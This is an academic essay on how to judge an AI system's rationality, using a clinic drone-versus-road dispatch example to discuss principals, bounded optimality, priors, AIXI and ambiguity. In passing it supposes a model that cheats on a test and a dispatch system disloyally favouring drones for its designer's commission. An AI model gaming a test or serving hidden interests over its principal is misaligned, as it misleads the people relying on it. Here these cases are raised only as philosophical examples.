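This test falls between following the literal instruction and following the principal's private wishes. If the assistant had chartered a helicopter, he would have met the deadline but probably exceeded his authority. If his boss secretly detested FedEx, he would still have done nothing wrong by using it. Similarly, suppose the head of the clinic tells the dispatch system to get her as much medicine as it can. Without other relevant information, the system should probably judge the options by the number of doses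 and send the drone. If she has also told it that 40 patients will die without a dose tonight, it should use the road. On this test, the relevant goal depends partly on the agent's information at the time, so the system should not be faulted for failing to follow wishes discovered only afterwards.

The test doesn't establish who the principal is, and with AI systems this is often the hard part. An agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of its own. Desai and Riedl think that computer science's theory of agents lacks anything like this duty, and that developers should add it. If the clinic is the principal, the system would presumably be disloyal if it favoured drones because its designer earns a commission on each flight, but the same choice might be loyal if the designer is the principal. Desai and Riedl apply agency law to software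 only by analogy, and they think it is a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. The analogy is weakest where the legal test depends on what the agent actually believed.

A system can also affect people who are neither its designer nor its user. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is consistency with the goals of a system's operator, from social alignment, which is consistency with the goals of society at large. A drone that flies low over a village every night could suit the designer and the clinic but disturb the villagers. The remedy depends on whether the operator is breaking a rule against this or there is no rule yet because nobody foresaw the problem.

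*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that looking for the right person's preferences is the wrong approach. People's preferences change over time, vary with context and leave some options unranked. They can also be objectionable even when they are coherent. The paper proposes judging a system instead by standards appropriate to its social role. A narrow tool would be judged by the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant by the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume to know exactly what someone wants and leaves hard choices to them. A good assistant might also refuse to harm other people.

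In their view, developers already do something like this, though they don't describe it that way. When people rate a language model's answers during training, they mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy them.

But who decides what a good assistant does? Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences, and there is a well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in its favour. Suppose that each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, that the machine does too, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, so does the machine. Then the machine's utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

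U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for making them equal, and applying his argument requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are the right thing to add. If most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, the model would score well on a simple sum of their enjoyment, but the copyright holders could reasonably object.

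Role-based standards seem to me a good way to decide which goal a system should have, but a less obvious way to judge whether it is rational. A con man who poses as a financial adviser violates nearly every standard of the role, yet he may be rational. The same could be true of a model that cheats on a test. Calling such a model irrational because it is a bad assistant assumes either that a goal can itself be irrational or that the model's real goal is the one its role requires.

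In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) goes further and objects to the whole rational-agent picture. She thinks it treats an AI system as an isolated individual, when what is right depends on relationships and circumstances, and she proposes drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that bases a person's identity on connections with others. She also argues that nobody can rationally optimise a utility function that is not completely known. This last claim is too strong. The dispatch system can choose well without knowing for certain whether the drone will arrive, and it could treat uncertainty about the clinic's priorities in a similar way, though someone would have to decide how to compare the possible goals.

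### Can a goal be irrational?

David Hume argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that we can call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work, and even then the error is strictly in the belief. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On his view, a dispatch system whose goal is to deliver no medicine makes no mistake by keeping every vehicle in the garage.

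Derek Parfit's best-known counterexample, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will mind it as much when it comes. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

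The man can be money-pumped, but this may not show that he is incoherent. Suppose that on Monday he has an appointment for a mildly painful treatment on Wednesday. He doesn't yet care about Tuesday's pain, so he pays a dollar to swap the appointment for an agonising treatment on Tuesday afternoon. On Tuesday morning he begins to care about the afternoon and pays another dollar to swap back. He has lost two dollars, but with foresight he could have avoided this by keeping his dollar on Monday or making the Tuesday booking irrevocable. He is exposed to the loss because his preferences change from one day to the next, as do those of dieters and people who set alarm clocks. A man who remained indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesday itself would not pay to swap back, and his attitude would be at least as odd.

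In a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Sharon Street argued that such a person can be coherent. She said we should imagine him in detail, with all his plans and attitudes fitting together, before deciding that he is making a mistake. She thought he would then seem less like someone who has missed a reason and more like someone profoundly different from us. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from his own values.

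Parfit and Street disagree about whether some reasons apply to an agent whatever it cares about. Parfit thought that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it. If he was right, rational goals have an objective limit, but if Street was right, the verdict depends on the agent, and a judge who applied his own feelings about Tuesdays would be wrong about the man. I react to the example as Parfit did, but I have the ordinary attitude to Tuesdays, so my reaction may be weak evidence.

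A designer could easily build a machine version by accident. If the server that records deliveries is down every Tuesday, a system that learns from those records gets no reward for Tuesday's doses. It might then hold back a hundred doses on Tuesday to deliver one on Wednesday. Everybody would call this a fault, because the clinic needs medicine on Tuesdays. A follower of Hume can object for the same reason, so we shouldn't count the objection as support for Parfit.

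### Four standards for a machine that takes time to think

A system with a perfectly sensible goal still has to pursue it on a particular machine. So far, the drone's chance of arriving has been 0.7. Suppose that this is an average. On half of all days the wind is bad and the chance is 0.5, and on the other half it is 0.9. The system already has the weather data it needs to tell which kind of day it is, but working through them takes time, and each minute of delay is as bad as delivering one dose fewer. If it counts doses, it can decide at once and send the drone, or it can compute first and then send the drone on good days and use the road on bad ones:

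Deciding at once: 0.7 × 100 = 70

Computing first: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 − cost of delay = 75 − cost of delay

Computing is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer than five doses. Given the same goal, data and odds, a machine that needs two minutes should compute, because doing so would yield 73 doses rather than 70, but a machine that needs eight minutes should not, because it would end up with 67.

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards that might apply here. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived, as if working this out took no time. It would get the full 75, but no machine can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments.

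A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds what would have been the best choice when it began deliberating, but by then it may be too late to act on it. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would run out of time and lose every tournament game.

An agent with *metalevel rationality* takes into account the time and resources that thinking uses. For each decision, it finds the best combination of computation and action. But deciding how much to compute is itself a computation, and it can be harder than the original problem.

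Russell and Subramanian therefore prefer *bounded optimality*, which applies to programs rather than to single actions or deliberations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run does better on average in the environments in question:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. The formula for perfect rationality is similar, but it takes the maximum over every possible way of responding to perceptions, including those that no program on the machine could produce in time.

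We can compare the standards by assuming that a metalevel system spends one minute deciding whether to compute:

| Standard | Two-minute machine | Eight-minute machine |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 75 | 75 |
| Calculative rationality | 73 | 67 |
| Metalevel rationality, with a minute to decide | 72 | 69 |
| Bounded optimality | 73 | 70 |

The bounded-optimal program saves the extra minute because its designer decided in advance whether to compute. This is an instance of a theorem that Russell and Subramanian prove for simple programs built from ready-made decision procedures. If each unit of delay lowers the value of a decision by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the quality of its decisions and t is the time it takes. For "send the drone", q is 70 and t is zero, while for the weather calculation, q is 75 and t is two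 or eight minutes.

Whether the calculation is worth doing depends on the environment as well as the machine. In a calmer region, the drone's chance of success might be 0.65 on bad days and 0.75 on good ones. The average is still 0.7, but the drone is now the better choice on both kinds of day, because it beats the road whenever its chance exceeds 0.6. The calculation can never change the decision there, so even the fast machine should skip it.

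Bounded optimality gives a definite answer once the machine, the environments and the utility function are fixed, but the answer may be impossible to find. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. An assessor can sometimes show that a system falls short by producing a better program for the same machine, but can rarely show that no better program exists.

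The standard also leaves out the choice of machine. The eight-minute system does as well as it can by sending the drone at once, but the clinic loses three more doses per dispatch than it would with the faster machine. If the faster machine costs only slightly more, buying the slower one may have been irrational.

### Rules that suit their surroundings

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued for studying agents with limited time and knowledge. He proposed that they *satisfice*, meaning they search only until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed this into the theory of *ecological rationality*, under which a simple rule is rational to the extent that it fits the structure of its environment.

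In one of their examples, students had to say whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two-thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego. All the German students did, although they knew much less about either city. Many had heard only of San Diego, and guessed that the city they recognised was larger. The guess works because people hear about large cities more often than small ones. It doesn't always work. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so the same guess would now be wrong.

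A rule that ignores some information can beat one that uses all of it. If the dispatch system has records of only ten flights, a complicated model may fit coincidences in those ten and predict the eleventh worse than a plain average would. "Use the road whenever it is open" needs no computing and is the best rule available where the drone's chance of success is always 0.5, though it would be a poor rule in the region where that chance is 0.9 on some days.

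Unlike Gigerenzer, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths think of these rules as solutions to an optimisation problem. Their *resource-rational* approach applies bounded optimality to people, by asking which mental strategy makes the best use of limited time and computing power. They use it, for instance, to explain anchoring, where people's estimates stay too close to an initial number. If each adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before, it makes sense to stop early. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource-rational models for AI systems that try to learn what people want, since such a system would otherwise mistake people's shortcuts for their preferences.

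### Can limits excuse any mistake?

The worry is that if we can choose the limits and the environment freely, we can make any behaviour count as rational. Suppose the system sends a drone into a hurricane. Someone could defend this as rational by saying that its machine was too slow to read the forecast, or that its designer built it for a region without hurricanes. The formula for bounded optimality does not prevent this. If we describe a machine so narrowly that it can run only one program, L_M contains only that program, which is therefore optimal.

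The limits and the environment have to be fixed on independent grounds, before looking at the behaviour they are supposed to excuse, so that the excuse can fail. If the system ignored the forecast because reading it took eight minutes, we can time the calculation. If a new processor cuts that to two minutes, the old program is no longer optimal, and a designer who keeps it needs another excuse. Similarly, we can check claims about hurricanes against the records.

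This reply works better for machines than for people, because an engineer can look up a processor's speed, while psychologists often have to infer the limits of human memory and attention from the same kind of behaviour they want to explain. Resource-rational analysis also encourages psychologists to revise their assumptions about these limits when a prediction fails, which is reasonable scientific practice but can let them explain away the failure.

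However, she still has to decide what counts as the machine. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts. If the weights are part of the machine, the network could not have done anything else, and none of its outputs is a mistake. If they are part of the program, as Russell and Subramanian's definition suggests, the network is suboptimal whenever other weights would do better, even if no known training method could find them. A sensible standard is probably somewhere in between, such as the best network the designer could have trained with the available data and budget. The hardware's specifications don't determine this standard, because it depends on what we can fairly expect of the designer.

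The environment is even harder to set, because the designer has to choose the probabilities in **E** before the first drone flies, when there are no flight records to check them against.

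## The starting probabilities

A system that has never flown a drone still needs some probability that one will arrive. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence in question. The agent then updates them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

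Suppose two clinics have dispatch systems that differ only in their priors, and neither has any flight records. The cautious dispatcher treats every chance of the drone arriving, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, so its average is 0.5. The confident dispatcher puts most of its weight on high chances, and its average is 0.9. Both measure utility in doses delivered. The cautious dispatcher expects 50 doses from the drone and uses the road, while the confident one expects 90 and sends the drone. Each maximises expected utility by its own probabilities. Is one of them irrational?

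According to the *uniqueness* thesis, a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to any given proposition. If that is true, at most one of the dispatchers has a rational belief about drones. *Permissivism* is the opposing view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude. Permissivists need not think that it always does, or that every attitude is allowed.

### Is there one right prior?

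*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends permissivism, partly with an example from Gideon Rosen in which paleontologists who have read the same books and papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It is hard to believe that most of them are irrational. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, so a defender of uniqueness could say that the paleontologists disagree because their evidence differs.

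This reply works well for some versions of the drone case. The confident dispatcher starts with the same probabilities the cautious dispatcher would reach after eight flights that all arrived. If the confident system's designer made eight successful test flights and built the results into its prior, the two systems have different evidence, so their probabilities can differ without violating uniqueness. The dispute is about the case where nobody made any test flights.

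Schoenfield doubts that hidden evidence can explain every reasonable disagreement. If small differences in background count as relevant evidence about dinosaurs, then a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio might have more relevant evidence than a paleontologist. She also asks what could make one number correct. Uniqueness requires a single real number for how confident one should be that there are more than three hundred elephants. It also requires an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that one must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. No general principle of reasoning seems precise enough to determine these numbers.

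Treating all possibilities equally gives different answers depending on what counts as a possibility. The cautious dispatcher spreads its belief evenly over the drone's *chance* of arriving. After two successful flights, it gives the next flight a 0.75 probability of success. Another system could spread its belief evenly over *sequences* of results. Three flights have eight possible sequences, and after two successes only two remain, one ending in a success and one in a crash. They started with equal weight, so the probability of a third success is still 0.5. This system never learns from earlier flights, however many drones arrive.

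The *no-free-lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalise this. Every learning method has the same expected error on unseen cases if we average over all possible patterns of outcomes with equal weight. One method can beat another only if some patterns are more likely than others, so a designer who wants a system to learn has to favour some patterns in advance. This does not mean that all priors are equally good. Giving every pattern equal weight is itself a prior, and a strange one, because it implies that past outcomes give no information about future ones.

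### White's pills

One of the two main complaints against permissivism is that the same evidence can't support both a claim and its denial, because whatever supports a claim counts equally against its denial. Schoenfield agrees, but thinks that evidence supports a claim only relative to *epistemic standards*, which are ways of weighing evidence that a person takes to lead to the truth. For a Bayesian, these are her prior and conditional probabilities. Two people can have different reasonable standards, but relative to any one set of standards, evidence never supports both a claim and its denial.

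The other complaint is that beliefs in permissive cases are arbitrary. Roger White imagines two pills, one that makes you believe a claim and one that makes you disbelieve it. You can study the evidence or swallow a pill at random. If both beliefs would be rational on that evidence, it seems a permissivist should think that taking a pill is as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, which is absurd.

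Schoenfield replies that it matters how the pill works. If it changes your belief but not your standards, you may end up with a belief that is unjustified by your own standards. If it also changes your standards, it replaces standards you trust with ones you now think are less likely to lead to the truth. In both cases, you should prefer looking at the evidence to taking the pill.

But why should you trust your own standards more than others that you admit are just as rational? Schoenfield answers that nobody, including defenders of uniqueness, can justify their basic standards without relying on them. This is true, but a defender of uniqueness at least thinks that people with rival standards are making a mistake, whereas a permissivist has given up that reason for discounting them. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, also argues that Schoenfield's appeal to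 standards fails to answer the objection, although he thinks the strategy is useful and develops another version of it.

The problem is harder for machines. Installing a prior in effect gives the system a pill that sets its standards, and the system has no earlier standards by which to refuse it. The designer does have standards, so Schoenfield's reply can explain why the designer shouldn't choose the prior by tossing a coin, but not if the designer has no view about drones and would be equally happy with either prior. In that case, the first patients at one clinic get their medicine by road and those at the other get it by drone, and nobody could give them a reason for the difference.

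If Schoenfield is right, both dispatchers may be rational, and the verdict on each is agent-dependent. A judge with a third prior would have to accept that both are rational if their standards are reasonable. This condition makes Schoenfield's view stricter than Foley's, on which a belief only has to meet the believer's own standards.

### What a hundred flights settle

An objectivist can grant that priors differ and argue that the difference doesn't last. Statisticians often represent beliefs about an unknown chance by a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). Each success adds one to a and each failure adds one to b. After s successes in n flights, the mean is therefore:

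(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The cautious dispatcher starts with Beta(1, 1) and the confident one with Beta(9, 1). Suppose both now receive the records of the same 100 flights, 70 of which arrived.

| | Prior | Mean before | First choice | Mean after | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious dispatcher | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | Road | 71/102 ≈ 0.696 | Drone |
| Confident dispatcher | Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | Drone | 79/110 ≈ 0.718 | Drone |

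The gap between them has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.02, and both figures are above the drone's threshold of 0.6, so both would choose the drone. If they instead used the square root of the number of doses, the threshold would be about 0.775 and both would choose the road.

This is an instance of a general result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. The guarantee, which relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, holds even if the future does not resemble the past. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a thousand, the agent's overall probability for any record is at least a thousandth of the probability that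 the true hypothesis gives it. If the agent's predictions kept being worse than those of the true hypothesis, its overall probability would eventually fall below this limit, which is impossible.

Convergence constrains priors, but only weakly. A dispatcher that is certain from the start that the drone's chance is either 0.8 or 0.9 has no grain of truth in its prior if the real chance is 0.5. It will settle on 0.8 and keep sending drones however many crash. Even with a grain of truth, convergence can be slow. If exactly half of all drones arrive, the confident dispatcher switches to the road after about 30 flights. A stubborn dispatcher with a Beta(900, 100) prior, which has the same mean of 0.9, needs about 3,000 flights and loses an average of ten doses per flight until it switches.

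Could a single prior cover every pattern that a computer could generate? Ray Solomonoff proposed one in the 1960s. It gives a string of data z the probability

M(z) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with z

A 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Simple patterns have short programs, so they start out more probable than complicated ones, but every computable pattern starts with a probability above zero.

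Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, show how much this prior covers. They take an ordinary Bayesian model, such as a dispatcher's prior over the drone's chance of arriving, and build a single machine that generates random data in the same way. As the record gets longer, the machine divides the range of possible chances more finely. The probability it gives any record, however long, stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's. Solomonoff's prior includes this machine among its programs, so the prior always gives a record at least a fixed fraction of the model's probability. The model must be computable and must not allow chances arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so both dispatchers' priors would need trimming near those extremes.

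However, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Solomonoff's definition uses a *universal machine*, one that can imitate every other machine, and there are infinitely many of these. The usual response is that the choice hardly matters. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explain that, for any string, the shortest descriptions in the programming languages LISP and Python differ in length by at most a fixed constant. Priors based on two universal machines likewise stay within constant factors of each other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that when the data follow a fixed computable rule, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

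A constant can still be very large. If one machine needs an extra 1,000 bits to imitate another, their probabilities for the same record may differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, while a hundred flights have only 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. *Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts that such a theory predicts only what holds for every choice of universal machine. If so, the theory gives no probability for the first flight.

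### The drone that never flies

The argument from convergence assumed that both dispatchers see the same hundred flights. But a dispatcher's choices partly determine what it sees.

Suppose the cautious dispatcher gets no records from elsewhere and picks whichever vehicle it expects to deliver more doses this time. It expects 50 doses from the drone, so it uses the road. It learns nothing about drones from that trip, so it still expects 50 the next time and uses the road again. If the drone's chance of arriving is really 0.7, the clinic loses an average of ten doses per dispatch for as long as this continues. The confident dispatcher sends the drone, sees it arrive about seven times in ten, and soon has a good estimate. The two dispatchers' estimates never converge, though both follow Bayes' rule perfectly and neither sees a result it had ruled out.

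We can blame this on short-sightedness. The cautious dispatcher expects a trial flight to deliver ten fewer doses than the road. It gives the drone an even chance of arriving. If the drone does arrive, the dispatcher raises that estimate to two-thirds and expects 66.7 doses from each later flight, 6.7 more than from the road. If the drone crashes, the dispatcher can return to the road. The expected gain is about 3.3 doses on each later dispatch, so a trial is worthwhile if more than three dispatches will follow it.

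With a different prior, looking ahead can make things worse. Suppose the dispatcher assigns a high probability to the hypothesis that a single drone flight would lead the authorities to close the clinic for good. The more weight it gives to the future, the less likely it is to send a drone, and it can only test the hypothesis by sending one. Leike and Hutter use a prior of this kind to show that the guarantees for prediction don't extend to action.

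### AIXI and the universal prior

Their subject is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's prior with expected utility theory. In each cycle, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Its *value* in an environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the expected average reward from following it there, with later rewards counting for less.

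AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate. A *universal prior* gives each of these a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to at most one. The standard choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on some universal machine. Adding up the environments' predictions, each multiplied by its weight, gives the *universal mixture*:

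ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same sum to measure the intelligence of any policy:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

*Legg-Hutter intelligence* is a policy's average performance over all computable environments, with simple ones usually given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights as AIXI, because AIXI then maximises that average.

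No computer can run AIXI, but researchers still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes "Universal AI" as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, calls AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The choice of universal machine is still a parameter, and Leike and Hutter show how much AIXI's behavior depends on it.

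### The dogmatic prior

For any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "always use the road", Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy in almost all circumstances.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an extra environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν pays a reward of zero from then on, which they call going to hell. They then mix the two:

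ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because it contains ξ and so every computable environment keeps some positive weight, and the total weight is allowed to be less than one.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Both parts of the mixture gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so their relative weights are still ½ to ε/2, or 1 to ε. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

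If the agent deviates from π, it gets nothing in ν, and in ξ it gets at most the maximum value of 1. Therefore:

Value of deviating ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

If the agent follows π, the two parts make the same predictions, so the value is the same as under ξ alone. Since ε/(1 + ε) is less than ε, following π is the only optimal choice whenever its value under ξ is above ε.

Let the reward for each dispatch be the number of doses delivered, divided by 100. With ε = 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. A dispatcher that has used the road for years expects about 0.6 from using it again, roughly sixty times the most it could expect from the drone. It would not try the drone even if ξ implied that drones always arrive. If π were "send two doses by bicycle", which earns 0.02, the dispatcher would stick to that instead.

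This agent would pass most of the tests of rationality discussed so far. Its preferences are coherent, it updates correctly, and it maximises expected utility. AIXI's estimate of the reward it will get from its current policy also converges to the truth. Only its beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently are wrong, and it never does anything that could correct them.

Under Uniqueness, such a prior is irrational unless it is the one correct prior. A permissivist can also reject it, since she only has to accept some range of priors and can insist that a fear of hell needs evidence. But she can't object that the evidence counts against the fear, because the agent has seen exactly what it would see if the fear were justified.

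### Who sets the weights?

The same construction undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. If we measure intelligence with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, some computable policy scores very close to the minimum, because a program can store what the worst possible agent would do for the first thousand or million steps, and discounting means that later steps barely affect the score. If we build an AIXI that is dogmatic about that policy, its score will also be close to the minimum.

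We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. If AIXI's first action is to use the road, we can define an environment where starting with the road leads to zero reward forever and starting with anything else leads to the maximum reward forever. We then give this environment a weight of 0.99 and the original mixture a weight of 0.01. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal mixture under which the policy scores as close as we like to the maximum.

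Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory. In one of their constructions, the dogmatic AIXI scores differently from the ordinary one because the agent has a different prior. In the other, the agent stays the same and only the weights in the measure, which are the assessor's prior, change. The second comes closer to assessor-dependence than anything in Marwala's argument, but two assessors who use different weights are calculating different quantities, and both can calculate them correctly. The theorems don't rule out a single correct set of weights, but they do show that universality is not enough to make a prior correct.

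A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard needs no weights, like the one that ruled out aircraft design R. Hutter proved that AIXI meets it for every universal prior, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy does too.

No policy σ can beat another policy π across all computable environments, in the sense of doing better in some and never worse. If σ does better somewhere, the two policies must act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does what π would do and no reward to any other. In that environment, σ does worse than π. Every policy therefore has some computable environments that suit it, and no policy can be in the position of design R.

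Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which resembles the no-free-lunch theorems even more closely. It applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, say 100. They choose a universal machine that scrambles the agent's first 100 actions, with every way of scrambling them equally likely. Whatever the agent does, its actions have the same distribution of effects, so every policy is optimal. The result no longer holds if the agent cares about more steps than the machine scrambles.

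### Can anything rule out the bad priors?

Most people respond that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, since nobody would design a computer with a built-in threat of hell. A definition of a *natural* machine would solve the problem, but nobody has found one that works. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another. He looked for a stable distribution, in which the machines that others imitate most easily would have the most weight, and proved that none exists.

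We could instead require that a machine and some agreed reference machine can each imitate the other with a short extra program. Leike and Hutter point out that choosing the reference machine then raises the same question. The requirement also might not exclude dogmatic priors. By their calculation, the dogmatic machine needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to imitate the ordinary one, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the extra program has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. This program could be quite short for a simple policy like "always use the road". The objection that such a machine is unnatural may well be right, but it depends on a judgement about which hypotheses to take seriously, and that judgement does not follow from the mathematics.

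A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore deliberately. In 2013, Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, a Bayesian agent that does this. The average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whichever universal machine is used.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a stronger result for a new agent called AIQI. Where AIXI models its environment, AIQI instead predicts the total reward that will follow each action, given how it normally behaves. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually gets within any chosen tolerance of the best achievable and stays there, if its other settings are suitable and its predictions have a grain of truth. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in all computable environments for tolerances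 below a quarter.

The grain of truth is hard to ensure here because the rewards AIQI predicts depend on its own future choices, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee rely on a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

Their theorem removes much of the arbitrariness in the long run, since any prior with a grain of truth is enough. But learning may take a very long time. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001. A dispatcher that started out convinced that the road was better would then pick the drone at random about once in 2,000 dispatches, and the theorem doesn't limit how long it could take to learn enough.

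Exploration can also be disastrous. Suppose a single drone flight really would close the clinic for good. An agent that explores at random will eventually close it. After that, every policy earns nothing, so the agent counts as optimal, because the standard compares its value with the best achievable from its *current* position. Leike and Hutter make the same point about BayesExp, which can meet its standard by entering a trap. It also has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. The dogmatic agent avoids such traps, but it also avoids every harmless action outside its policy.

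The remaining option is to consider fewer environments. An agent doesn't need to explore where its actions don't affect what it can learn, as when it predicts the next bit of a sequence and then sees it. Even there, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. If the agent cares only about its next reward, the threat of hell doesn't affect its choices and AIXI predicts well. But the same short-sightedness kept the cautious dispatcher on the road, so it isn't a general solution.

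The best positive result concerns environments without traps. In an *ergodic Markov decision process*, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Leike and Hutter note that if an agent in such an environment looks further and further ahead as time goes on, the Bayes-optimal policy's value converges to the best achievable one. The dogmatic prior does no harm there because this class of environments excludes hell, a state that the agent can't leave.

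Excluding an environment amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so the designer has still chosen a prior. She may have good grounds for that choice. If the clinic has money for replacement drones and a permit the authorities can't revoke, she can safely assume that it can recover from a crash, and let the dispatcher experiment. Without such a permit, the assumption is a guess that records of road deliveries can't test.

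## Being able to convince others, and not being convinced that one is wrong

The cautious dispatcher started with a probability of 0.5 that a drone would arrive, and the confident one started with 0.9. A designer who can't justify either number might tell the system only that the probability is somewhere between them. The system would then have to decide what to send without a single expected utility to maximise.

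Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example of this kind of uncertainty in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win a prize if a ball drawn at random has a colour you bet on.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow wins under either bet. People who choose this way can explain that they took the bet with known odds each time. Ellsberg reported that some of them stood by both choices after thinking about the conflict.

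### Two tests of persuasion

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) defines rationality for such cases in terms of persuasion. A choice is *objectively* rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right. It is *subjectively* rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong.

They suggest thinking of "being able to convince" as "having a proof". A proof may draw on scientific facts, statistical analysis, the decision maker's preferences, and axioms such as transitivity. Objective rationality therefore applies to each preference separately, since each has its own proof, while subjective rationality applies to all her preferences together, because others could show her that she is wrong by pointing out that two of them conflict.

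In a longer working-paper version, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) compare the two ideas to criminal and civil law. A criminal court needs proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to convict, and if it has no proof either way, it acquits by default. A civil court has no obvious default, so it must find for one party even when the case is close.

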